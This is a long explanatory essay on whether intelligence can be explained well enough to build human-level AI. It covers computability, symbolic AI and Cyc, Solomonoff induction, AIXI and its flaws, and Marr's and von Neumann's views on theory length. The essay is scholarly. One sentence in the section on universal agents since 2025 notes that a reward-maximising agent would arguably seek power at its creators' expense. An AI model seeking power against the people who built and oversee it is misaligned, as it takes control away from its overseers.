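# Whether intelligence can be explained well enough to build human-level AI, and the objection that it is more than mechanism

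## The question, the two routes and the objection

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can do, about as well. There are two classic plans for building one. The theory route is to find out how intelligence works in enough detail to write the explanation as a program. The copying route is to measure a brain and reproduce its parts and connections in a computer, which might work even if nobody understood how brains think. Today's AI came mostly from a third method, the training route, in which engineers write a short learning procedure and the system learns the rest from data and practice.

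Some people think every such plan must fail because intelligence depends on something that no mechanism has, so people can neither fully explain it nor build it. Opponents call this the mystical view. A "mechanism" here is a set of parts whose lawful interactions produce a behaviour, where no part already has the ability being explained. A clock is a mechanism in this sense because no gear inside it can tell the time. A theory of thought that placed a small thinker inside the head would not describe a mechanism, because the small thinker's own thinking would still need an explanation.

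The dispute involves two separate questions, whether intelligence is the work of a mechanism and whether people could explain that mechanism well enough to build from the explanation. Someone may hold that the brain is entirely physical machinery and still doubt that anyone will ever write down how it works. Engineers can also build things they cannot explain. In an article by Johnson of UC San Diego, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen says of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, that "we do not understand why we were successful".

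### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals and solve problems across many kinds of situation, judged by what a system does, regardless of whether it feels anything. This is close to a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled in 2007 from more than 70 earlier ones: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places their definition among those nearest to a consensus. Because it doesn't mention neurons or language, it can apply to a person, a program or a desert ant finding its way home.

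A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), treats consciousness and intelligence as distinct concepts, so either could in principle occur without the other. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that may beat most people at calculus but that few would call conscious. The program can do nothing else, which is why a definition of intelligence needs the phrase "many kinds of situation". Seth cautions that consciousness might turn out to be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. If so, a machine without it would be less capable in some observable way.

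Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Johnson reports that their standard for human-level intelligence is breadth, meaning competence in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They do not require a humanlike design, or perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual person has either of those two. The philosopher Edward Feser objected in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, that one must first clarify what it would mean for a machine to have intelligence at all.

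He has a point, because a behavioural definition settles part of the question by choice. If "intelligence" means an inner grasp of things beyond any performance, a machine could do all of a person's intellectual work and still lack it. But a critic who accepts that a machine could do all that work has conceded that human-level AI is possible in the sense used here. They still disagree only about what to call the machine, or what goes on inside it.

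### What would count as explaining it

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) thought that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

At the most abstract level, one states what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in one pile or two. Returning an item for a refund should bring the net spending back to zero. These conditions do not quite define addition, though Marr held that they do. A register that rolled over to zero at $100, like an old car's odometer, would satisfy all of them, so a complete account of what a cash register computes would have to rule that out.

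The next level down is the procedure, which consists of a way of writing the numbers and a series of steps for working on them. Suppose a register that uses decimal numerals adds 3.47 and 2.85. It starts at the right, where 7 and 5 make 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. Then 4, 8 and the carried 1 make 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, 3, 2 and the carried 1 make 6, for a total of 6.32. Binary numerals would work just as well, with different steps, but Roman numerals would make the job much harder. The bottom level is the material, such as gears in an old register or transistors in a newer one. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with a very different physical device. Marr's more unusual example is a tic-tac-toe machine that never loses, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

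The levels constrain one another only loosely, in that a theory at one level can have several realisations at the level below. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which presents Marr's scheme as the standard approach, calls this "multiple realizability". This is why an explanation of human intelligence, if anyone had one, might be implemented in silicon.

The theory route needs a buildable theory, which is an explanation of intelligence detailed enough for someone to write the system from it, without copying a brain or leaving the content to training. Of the levels above, it has to cover what intelligence computes and by what procedure. The choice of material is then an engineering problem. Many true and interesting statements about the brain fall well short of this. One example is the idea, familiar in neuroscience, that the brain predicts its inputs. To implement it, a programmer would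 need to know which inputs the brain predicts, how far ahead, in what form it holds its predictions, what it does when they are wrong, and how a good forecast of rain leads to picking up an umbrella. Most of the work is in answering these questions, which the general principle leaves open.

The copying route starts from Marr's bottom level. If engineers reproduce what the brain's material does in enough detail, the copy should carry out the same procedure, whether or not anyone can state it.

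### What a computer can work out

Both plans assume that a computer could do what the brain does. Something is computable if a computer with enough time and memory could work it out by following a step-by-step procedure. In the mid-1930s, the mathematicians Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each independently defined this idea precisely.

Logicians already had the informal notion of an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able, in principle, to follow them with only pencil and paper, and without needing insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a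 fixed list of rules. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out every effective method. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any other such machine, given a description of it on the tape. Ordinary digital computers follow the same logical plan with a finite memory.

Some things are not computable. One can give every possible program its own whole number, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so there must be real numbers whose digits no program can print. A more concrete example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given Turing machine will eventually stop or run forever. No Turing machine can do this correctly for every Turing machine.

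The Church-Turing thesis does not by itself show that a computer can simulate a brain. Church and Turing were concerned with what a human clerk can calculate by rote, which does not settle what neurons, or physical objects in general, can do. The philosopher John Searle, who argued against the idea that computers think, wrote in 1992 that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations and that this "follows trivially" from the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the inference. The argument needs the further premise that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The encyclopedia calls this premise the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram. It refers to a degree of accuracy because many physical quantities vary continuously, and a machine that works in discrete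 steps can only approximate them.

Whether that premise is true remains an open question. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics can start in a computable state and later behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate, but nobody knows whether the starting states they used are physically possible. So calling the brain a mechanism does not show that it is computable, although the known exceptions are mathematical constructions, and nobody has found one in a brain. Computability would also not be enough for the theory route, because a program for human-level intelligence could exist without anyone knowing how to write it.

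### How the routes parted

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, traced the split between theory and brain-modelling to the early 1950s. They wrote that the few people who had begun to see that computers could be more than number crunchers divided into two camps. One camp saw the computer as a system for manipulating mental symbols, took problem solving as the model case of intelligence, and relied on logic. The other saw it as a medium for modelling the brain, took learning as the model case, and relied on statistics.

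Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the Rand Corporation, led the symbol camp. By 1955 they had concluded that strings of bits can stand for anything, including features of the real world, and that a program can supply the rules relating one symbol to another. They later proposed that a physical device that manipulates symbols by rules is both "necessary and sufficient" for general intelligence. "Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system, properly organised, can be generally intelligent. "Necessary" is the bolder claim, since it implies that a human brain too will prove on analysis to be manipulating symbols by rules. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis has reason to look for those symbols and rules, and that search is the original form of the theory route.

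The brain modellers started from D. O. Hebb's 1949 suggestion that a mass of neurons could learn if the connection between two neurons grew stronger when they fired together. Frank Rosenblatt, who took up the idea, expected intelligent behaviour to be very hard to specify formally, and thought it easier to specify a physical system and study how it behaved. Researchers in the symbol camp asked what logical structure a system must have to exhibit some property X. Rosenblatt preferred to ask "what kind of a system can evolve property X?", and he believed he could answer that in a number of cases without first knowing the logical structure.

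Both approaches had encouraging early results. Newell and Simon's programs solved puzzles and proved theorems in elementary logic, and Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network with adjustable connections, learned to sort patterns into classes. Both sides then made exaggerated claims. Around 1965 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a rival laboratory at MIT, began circulating drafts of a book on what perceptrons cannot do. They proved, for instance, that a one-layer perceptron cannot tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even unless it is impractically large. The proofs did not extend to networks with more layers, but most researchers thought they discredited the whole approach, and by 1970 only a few underfunded groups still worked on it. By 1988 the symbol programme had stalled on everyday common sense, and multilayer networks were attracting many researchers.

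The brothers were hardly neutral, since Hubert had argued from the 1960s that there may be no theory behind everyday understanding to write down. But their description of the two camps does not depend on his being right. Rosenblatt modelled the brain by building idealised networks and letting them learn. He did not measure anybody's brain, so his approach is not quite the copying route. Copying and training both take up his bet that one can get the behaviour first and explain it later, or possibly never.

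### What an objector has to show

If people can explain intelligence in a buildable theory, the theory route is open. If they cannot, but the brain is a mechanism and they can reproduce it, the copying route is open. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gave a compact version of the case for copying, which *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a page on the Alignment Forum, sets out in steps:

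1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters (a nuclear war, say), there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain means reproducing its behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need only match the behaviour. No step in the argument mentions a theory of intelligence, so doubting that there will ever be such a theory is not enough to refute it. One can still deny that step 2 is possible without a theory. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, emulation must wait until people know which physical structure in the brain implements the mind's program. If so, copying a brain depends on a good deal of explanation, and the two routes are less independent than they look.

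Even if copying and theory both failed, a learning procedure might still reach human-level ability from data. Anyone who wants to rule out human-level AI therefore has to show that none of the three routes can work. A lack of progress so far is not enough to rule out a route, as the revival of neural networks after 1970 illustrates.

Most objections are narrower than the mystical view. Doubt that common sense has a theory counts against trying to write intelligence down, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus left open whether networks would do better. A proof that intelligence is not computable would rule out every plan that runs on a digital computer, but not a machine of some other kind. The mystical view rules out every kind of machine, but its defender has more to prove. They have to identify something that no mechanism could have, and then show that people's ability to solve problems depends on it.

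Few defenders of the objection would call their position mystical. The word comes mostly from their critics, as in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which compares doubts about machine intelligence with Lord Kelvin's belief that the influence of life on matter was beyond scientific inquiry. The word also fits some sceptics badly. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that all thinking is computation, but according to the Gifford Archives he holds that science can explain consciousness, though it does not yet have the tools. A review in Plus Magazine notes that he lists a view "based on religious mysticism" as only one of several accounts of the mind, and it is not the one he holds.

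## Building from a theory: from a definition of intelligence to a program

To build AI from a theory, a researcher states what intelligence does, derives a procedure for doing it, writes the procedure as a program and tests the program. Two attempts have gone far enough to show where this is difficult. Symbolic AI started from how people solve puzzles and produced many working programs, each good at a narrow range of tasks. The theory of universal agents started from a mathematical definition of doing well in any environment. It produced a one-line formula for an ideal agent, but no computer can run it.

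### Problem solving as search

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns such as groups of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into larger structures called expressions, and the system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression "designates" an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a chess program's record of the board designates the board because it lets the program choose moves that depend on the board's position. Some expressions designate processes, and the system can carry those processes out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

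Newell and Simon's claim that a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence was an empirical hypothesis. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors learned what kind of cause to look for but not which particular germs. The hypothesis is far from enough to build an intelligent program, since an ordinary office computer is also very nearly a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon therefore added a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by searching.

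On this account, a system needs a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates in order to have a problem. For example, to solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, a crude generator would substitute one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the desired form, X on the left and a number on the right, and removes the differences. It subtracts 2X from both sides to remove the 2X on the right, which gives 3X + 3 = 15. It then subtracts 3 from both sides to remove the 3 on the left, which gives 3X = 12. Dividing by 3 gives X = 4. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis, and it was the core of their General Problem Solver of about 1957. They got many of that program's basic mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud while working on problems.

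The algebra is easy because every step leads towards the answer. Usually several moves look possible, and each opens up several more. With 30 options at every step, there are 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 possible sequences of four steps. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote in 1955 to prove theorems in logic, worked backwards from the theorem, searching for statements that would imply it, until it reached something already known. It also used a rudimentary form of best-first search, continuing from whichever partial result looked closest to the goal. Newell and Simon wrote that, for a system with limited time, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

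They acknowledged that after twenty years, few programs performed at a professional level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. Programs for chess, puzzles and some kinds of theorem proving performed like competent amateurs. Programs for vision, understanding speech and moving robots were far below human ability.

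Chess offers one possible reason for the gap. Programs searched trees of sometimes a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The grandmasters seemed to rely on stored knowledge of about 50,000 familiar patterns, each suggesting what to do. A program would need comparable knowledge, which the search hypothesis does not provide.

It also assumes that someone has already found a good way to represent the problem. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a checkerboard missing two diagonally opposite corners, asking whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the remaining 62. A program that tried arrangements one by one could take impractically long. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one of each, so once somebody thinks of counting colours,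 they can see without any search that the tiles cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon said that how a program could come up with its own way of representing a new situation was still at the frontier of research.

### Writing common sense in logic

In the late 1950s the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, proposed a way to supply the missing knowledge. His planned program, the Advice Taker, would store knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deduce what to do from them. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to be at the airport, and his car is also at home. From general rules about where one can walk and where one can drive, the program would deduce that he can get there by walking to the car and then driving. People could teach the program something by adding a sentence, without changing the rest of the code, and the program could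 use the same sentence for many purposes.

Everyday knowledge is awkward to write in logic. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) compared "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but all Swedes share one king and not one mother. People know this without thinking about it, but a logical version has to state it. Most everyday rules also hold only by default. Even the rule that each person has an older biological mother must have exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people.

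Builders of symbolic systems also face a trade-off between what a logic can express and how fast a program can reason in it. According to Lenat and Marcus, a logic that can express anything one can say in English makes the inference program far too slow. Most builders settled for a faster logic that can express much less.

### Cyc

The largest trial of McCarthy's idea was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat had earlier written programs that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc*, reproduced on neonvagabond.xyz, traces the plan to Lenat's disappointment with these programs, which started well but stalled once they had used up their initial rules. Lenat concluded that a program needed a broad base of common sense before it could keep learning. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) also presented the project as a cure for brittleness,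 the tendency of software to fail on problems its builders had not foreseen.

Staff would first enter the common sense by hand, as millions of facts and rules. Lenat predicted that the system could then learn the rest by itself, by reading ordinary text and running scientific experiments. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)* (Wolfram, 2023), he called the method a classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

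By the mid-1990s, the CYC project had taken a person-century of work. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, counted about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, or roughly 10,000 axioms per person per year. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from the same decade, the interviewer pointed out that the estimate of how many rules the system would need had risen from one million to two million and then four million. The interviewee replied, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." The system would need another 20 to 40 million items of ordinary knowledge over the following decade.

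Cycorp, the company that took over the work, had 54 employees besides Lenat in 2005 and paid for the research by selling services, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example of that work. Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Lenat wanted Cyc to make sensible inferences like this, but for each new customer, Cycorp's staff still had to interview experts and go through documents to supply the relevant knowledge.

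Liu puts the project's totals at 40 years, 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million rules, or a little under $7 per rule. Cyc never reached the stage at which it would learn for itself, and Liu, a critic, judges the project a failure that produced no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also complains that Cycorp's secrecy made its claims hard for outsiders to check. In 2023 Lenat still maintained that Cyc had overcome the trade-off between expressiveness and speed and could reason in a rich logic in real time. But by then he and Marcus were arguing that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine Cyc's approach with language models, so even Lenat no longer expected hand-written rules to be enough on their own.

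The failure of one project, Cyc, does not prove that common sense has no theory. Cyc might have succeeded with 300 million rules or a better logic. But its logical language and methods of inference, which could be called a theory, were a small part of the work. Most of the effort went into the knowledge itself, and nobody found a principle from which that knowledge could be derived. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later made a general argument against building in knowledge by hand.

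### Program length and Solomonoff's rule

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction that needs no built-in facts about the world. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million alternating zeros and ones can be produced by a short program, such as "print 01 half a million times". The shortest program that produces the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as one that contains the whole list.

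The length depends on the programming language. But a program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, and the translator has a fixed size. Changing the language can therefore change program lengths by at most a constant, however long the output is. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem.

Solomonoff's rule treats every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. This is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The rule then discards every program whose output contradicts the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

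Suppose the data so far are 010101, and consider just four programs with made-up lengths.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Fits 010101? | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 5 | 1/32 | No | – |
| Print 01 forever | 8 | 1/256 | Yes | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 0 forever | 12 | 1/4096 | Yes | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 12 | 1/4096 | Yes | 1 |

The shortest program has the largest weight, but the second bit of the data rules it out. Of the others, "print 01 forever" weighs 16 times as much as either of the 12-bit programs. The programs that predict a 0 next have a total weight of 16 + 1 = 17, and the one that predicts a 1 has a weight of 1, so the probability of a 0 is 17/18, or about 94%. If the next bit is a 0, the program that predicted a 1 is ruled out too. The remaining two predict different eighth bits, and the rule gives a probability of 16/17 that it will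 be a 1. The actual rule does the same with all of the infinitely many possible programs.

Unlike Occam's razor alone, this method has a guaranteed limit on its prediction errors, assuming only that the source of the data is computable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that when the data come from a program with no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of that program's length. For a random source whose shortest program has K bits, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most K × ln 2, however long the data run. If K is 1,000, the limit is about 693, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

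### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended this from prediction to action in 2000. His agent, AIXI, deals with its environment in cycles. In each one it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice of action at time *t* as:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

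It is easiest to read from the right:

- *U* is a universal Turing machine, the "reference machine" on which all the programs run.
- *q* is a program for that machine, and serves as a hypothesis about how the environment works. ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> is Solomonoff's weight.
- *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and the number below each gives its time step.
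- The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the listed actions, output exactly the listed observations and rewards. For the steps already past, these are what the agent really received, so a program that contradicts its experience drops out.
- *m* is the number of further steps the agent looks ahead, and the square bracket is the total reward from now until then.
- Each sum over *o* and *r* covers every response the environment might give. Each "max" takes the best action available to the agent at that later step.
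- "arg max" picks out the current action with the highest resulting total, which is *a*<sub>*t*</sub>*.

Suppose AIXI has one pull left, a choice of two levers, and only two programs that still fit its observations. The first program is two bits shorter than the second, so it has four times the weight, or 80% of the total. If the first program is right, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. If the second is right, the left lever gives nothing and the right gives 10. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right. If it had more pulls left, the calculation would also include the value of finding out which program is correct. AIXI therefore explores when the expected gain from that information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it.

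The theory also supplies a measure of intelligence. In 2007 Legg and Hutter gave their verbal definition a mathematical form:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here π is a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, and ν is a computable environment. *V* is the reward the policy can expect in that environment, and *w* is the environment's weight, which is larger for simpler environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, explains that no other agent does better than AIXI on the weighted average over all environments, though AIXI does not earn the most reward in every one.

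This is an unusually complete answer to Marr's top-level question of what the system computes and why, but a builder would still need a procedure for computing it.

### Why nobody can run it

Adding up the weights in the formula requires knowing which programs output the observed history. Some programs print part of it and then keep running without printing anything. Because of the halting problem, there is no general method for telling whether such a program will ever print another symbol. AIXI is therefore not computable.

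One can approximate AIXI by running more programs for longer. Hutter described a version called AIXI*tl* that considers only programs up to a length *l* and runs each for at most a time *t* per cycle. But there are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of just 100 bits, the length of about a dozen letters of text. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. An agent with 4 possible actions and 16 possible perceptions faces 64 combinations per step, or about 280 trillion sequences over eight steps.

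A faster computer would help a little with these computing demands, but not with the problem Leike and Hutter found, which is that AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem ensures that this choice hardly matters for prediction, but they showed that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

Their main example starts with any computable policy, however bad. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight and leaves about ε for the usual mixture of environments. As long as the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the usual mixture predict the same experiences, so nothing the agent observes can change their relative weights. Breaking the policy has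 an expected value below ε on a scale from 0 to 1, because it can yield reward only if the punishing environment isn't the real one. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the policy gets every third bit right. It earns 1/3 on average, so with a small ε AIXI follows it indefinitely, even though random guessing would earn 1/2. A predictor avoids this problem because the next bit shows whether its prediction was right, while an agent never sees what would have followed from an action it didn't take.

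The same construction undermines the measure of intelligence. AIXI scores close to the minimum on some reference machines, and any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. An obvious test is whether the machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with only a short translator, and theirs needs at most 10 extra bits when ε is one in a thousand. Forcing the agent to explore more helps, and a variant called BayesExp approaches the best achievable average reward on any reference machine. However, it has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric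 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds another choice of starting weights that stops AIXI*tl* from taking any action at all.

### What an approximation learned to play

Veness and colleagues built the first practical agent derived from AIXI, and they had to replace both of its computationally demanding parts. They replaced the set of all possible programs with a family of simple models that predict the next bit from at most the previous 96, and still gave the simpler models more weight. The agent sampled between 250 and 25,000 possible futures at each step, depending on the game, instead of examining them all, and concentrated on the promising ones.

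The same agent then learned several small games from scratch, without being told the rules. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze and can sense only whether the neighbouring cells are walls. In another, the player chooses between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. It can listen first, but what it hears is right only 85% of the time. A third game, Kuhn poker, is a simplified poker with three cards. The table shows roughly what the agent needed to play close to optimally on a workstation with eight processor cores.

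| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

For tic-tac-toe, this means about 100,000 games to beat an opponent that moves at random. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could perceive only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable.

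These results showed that the theory could produce a working program, which had been an open question at the time. But the agent would do poorly in any world that its small family of models could not predict, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. AIXI's own method of deciding when to explore also required too much computation, so they made the agent take random actions while it was learning.

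### Universal agents since 2025

Researchers are still repairing the theory. The theory assumes that AIXI stands outside its environment and that nothing in the environment can alter how it chooses. A real agent runs on hardware that someone could damage or reprogram. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most obvious fix, letting the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this fails, and the paper reports both positive and negative results.

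AIXI has a related difficulty with other agents. It considers only computable environments, which excludes any environment containing a second AIXI, because AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world and must reason about others like themselves. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward signal with more general goals, partly because an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense.

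None of this has produced a practical design. Genewein and colleagues write that algorithms that scale remain "elusive", and that the theory contributed little to the development of modern AI. They do see a connection in hindsight, since training a large model to predict text can be viewed as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor. If they are right, the theory may help explain why today's systems work.

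### What the builder still had to supply

Symbolic AI explained how a machine can reason to a solution once it has a suitable representation of the problem, a set of possible moves and the relevant facts. Programmers could supply all of these for algebra or logic, but they never managed to do so for everyday life, even with 30 million rules.

AIXI doesn't need a hand-made representation or a list of facts, because its programs already include every computable way of describing the world, and experience shows which ones fit. But it has no way to find good programs in a reasonable time. Veness and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a small family of models that were quick to work with, which determined what their agent could learn. Someone also has to choose the reference machine, which sets the probability the agent gives each program before it has seen anything.

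In an essay in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Seymour Papert argued that both the symbol camp and the neural-network camp were mistaken to look for one universal mechanism. A molecular biologist may find out how life began, he wrote, without learning how a tiger looks. Similarly, even if all thinking involves search, or weighing hypotheses by their simplicity, knowing this would not explain how anyone understands a joke. Genewein and colleagues compare their theory to thermodynamics, which does not by itself tell anyone how to build a modern engine. This comparison is kinder to the theory, since thermodynamics is true and engineers use it, but by making it they also concede that the design has to come from somewhere else.

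Legg proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex. This is relevant to whether the missing part could ever be short.

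## How long a theory of intelligence would have to be

The part that Cyc and AIXI were each missing may be very long. A billion-page theory could be correct and still be useless to an engineer, so building human-level AI this way requires a correct theory of intelligence that is short enough for people to find, read and program.

### Objects that are their own simplest description

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, published in 1951, the mathematician John von Neumann started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's proof that a finite network of simplified model neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. So if someone claims that no machine could perform some mental function, and describes that function exactly, then some network can perform it. Von Neumann thought people could always describe any single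 piece of behaviour this way, and he called denying this "a form of logical mysticism".

Von Neumann was much less sure that anyone could describe all of it together. A triangle with straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines, or are merely suggested by shading. Each addition makes the description longer, and recognising triangles is a tiny part of seeing that one thing looks like another. He saw no basis for saying whether a full account of visual analogy would take thousands of volumes, millions, or an impractical number. A description of what a simple device does is shorter than its wiring diagram, but he suspected that the wiring diagram of the visual brain might be the shortest description of what it does.

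In the discussion afterwards, he suggested as a practical standard that the description should be short enough that it "can be read in a lifetime". He guessed that people could describe the outward behaviour of the nervous system in 10 or 20 years. But a network drawn up from that description alone might be far bigger than a brain, and possibly too big for the physical universe. So even a complete description of what the brain does would not be enough to build from, because the builder also has to know how the brain does it all with so little material.

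Von Neumann had no proof of this, and he still believed that understanding the nervous system required a new, essentially logical theory. If he was right about the wiring diagram, copying the brain would still be a possible way to build human-level AI.

### Marr's Type 1 and Type 2 theories

David Marr drew a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977), five years before he published his three levels. Some problems have what he called a Type 1 theory, a clean account of what the system computes and why. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Mathematicians know exactly what it computes, and engineers can compute it in several ways, including one that uses lenses and light.

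Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory. In these problems, many processes act at once, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr's candidate was protein folding, in which a long chain of smaller molecules settles into a particular shape. Many forces act on the chain as it moves, but only a few are decisive at any moment, and those few keep changing. A simplified theory has to leave out some of the forces, so it will fail if each one is crucial at some stage.

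Marr thought parts of vision were like this. The psychologist Béla Julesz had a clean theory of when people can tell two textures apart, based on simple statistics of the two images. But he then found textures that differed in those statistics and still looked the same. Marr replaced the theory with an untidy set of processes for grouping lines and edges. He argued that evolution had probably added such processes one at a time, so nobody should expect a single principle behind them. He suspected English grammar might have no Type 1 theory either.

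Nobody can tell from a failed search whether a clean theory exists. Marr worried that researchers might waste years looking for a principle where there is none, or might write a large, clumsy program that works but buries the key idea under hundreds of small programming decisions. He also described a spectrum between the two types, so intelligence could easily have clean theories for some of its parts and none for the whole.

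### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved the suspicion correct, at least for prediction. He asked whether a program that computers can run could be nearly as short and as general as Solomonoff's rule. The answer also matters for agents, since an agent has to predict which of its actions will bring rewards.

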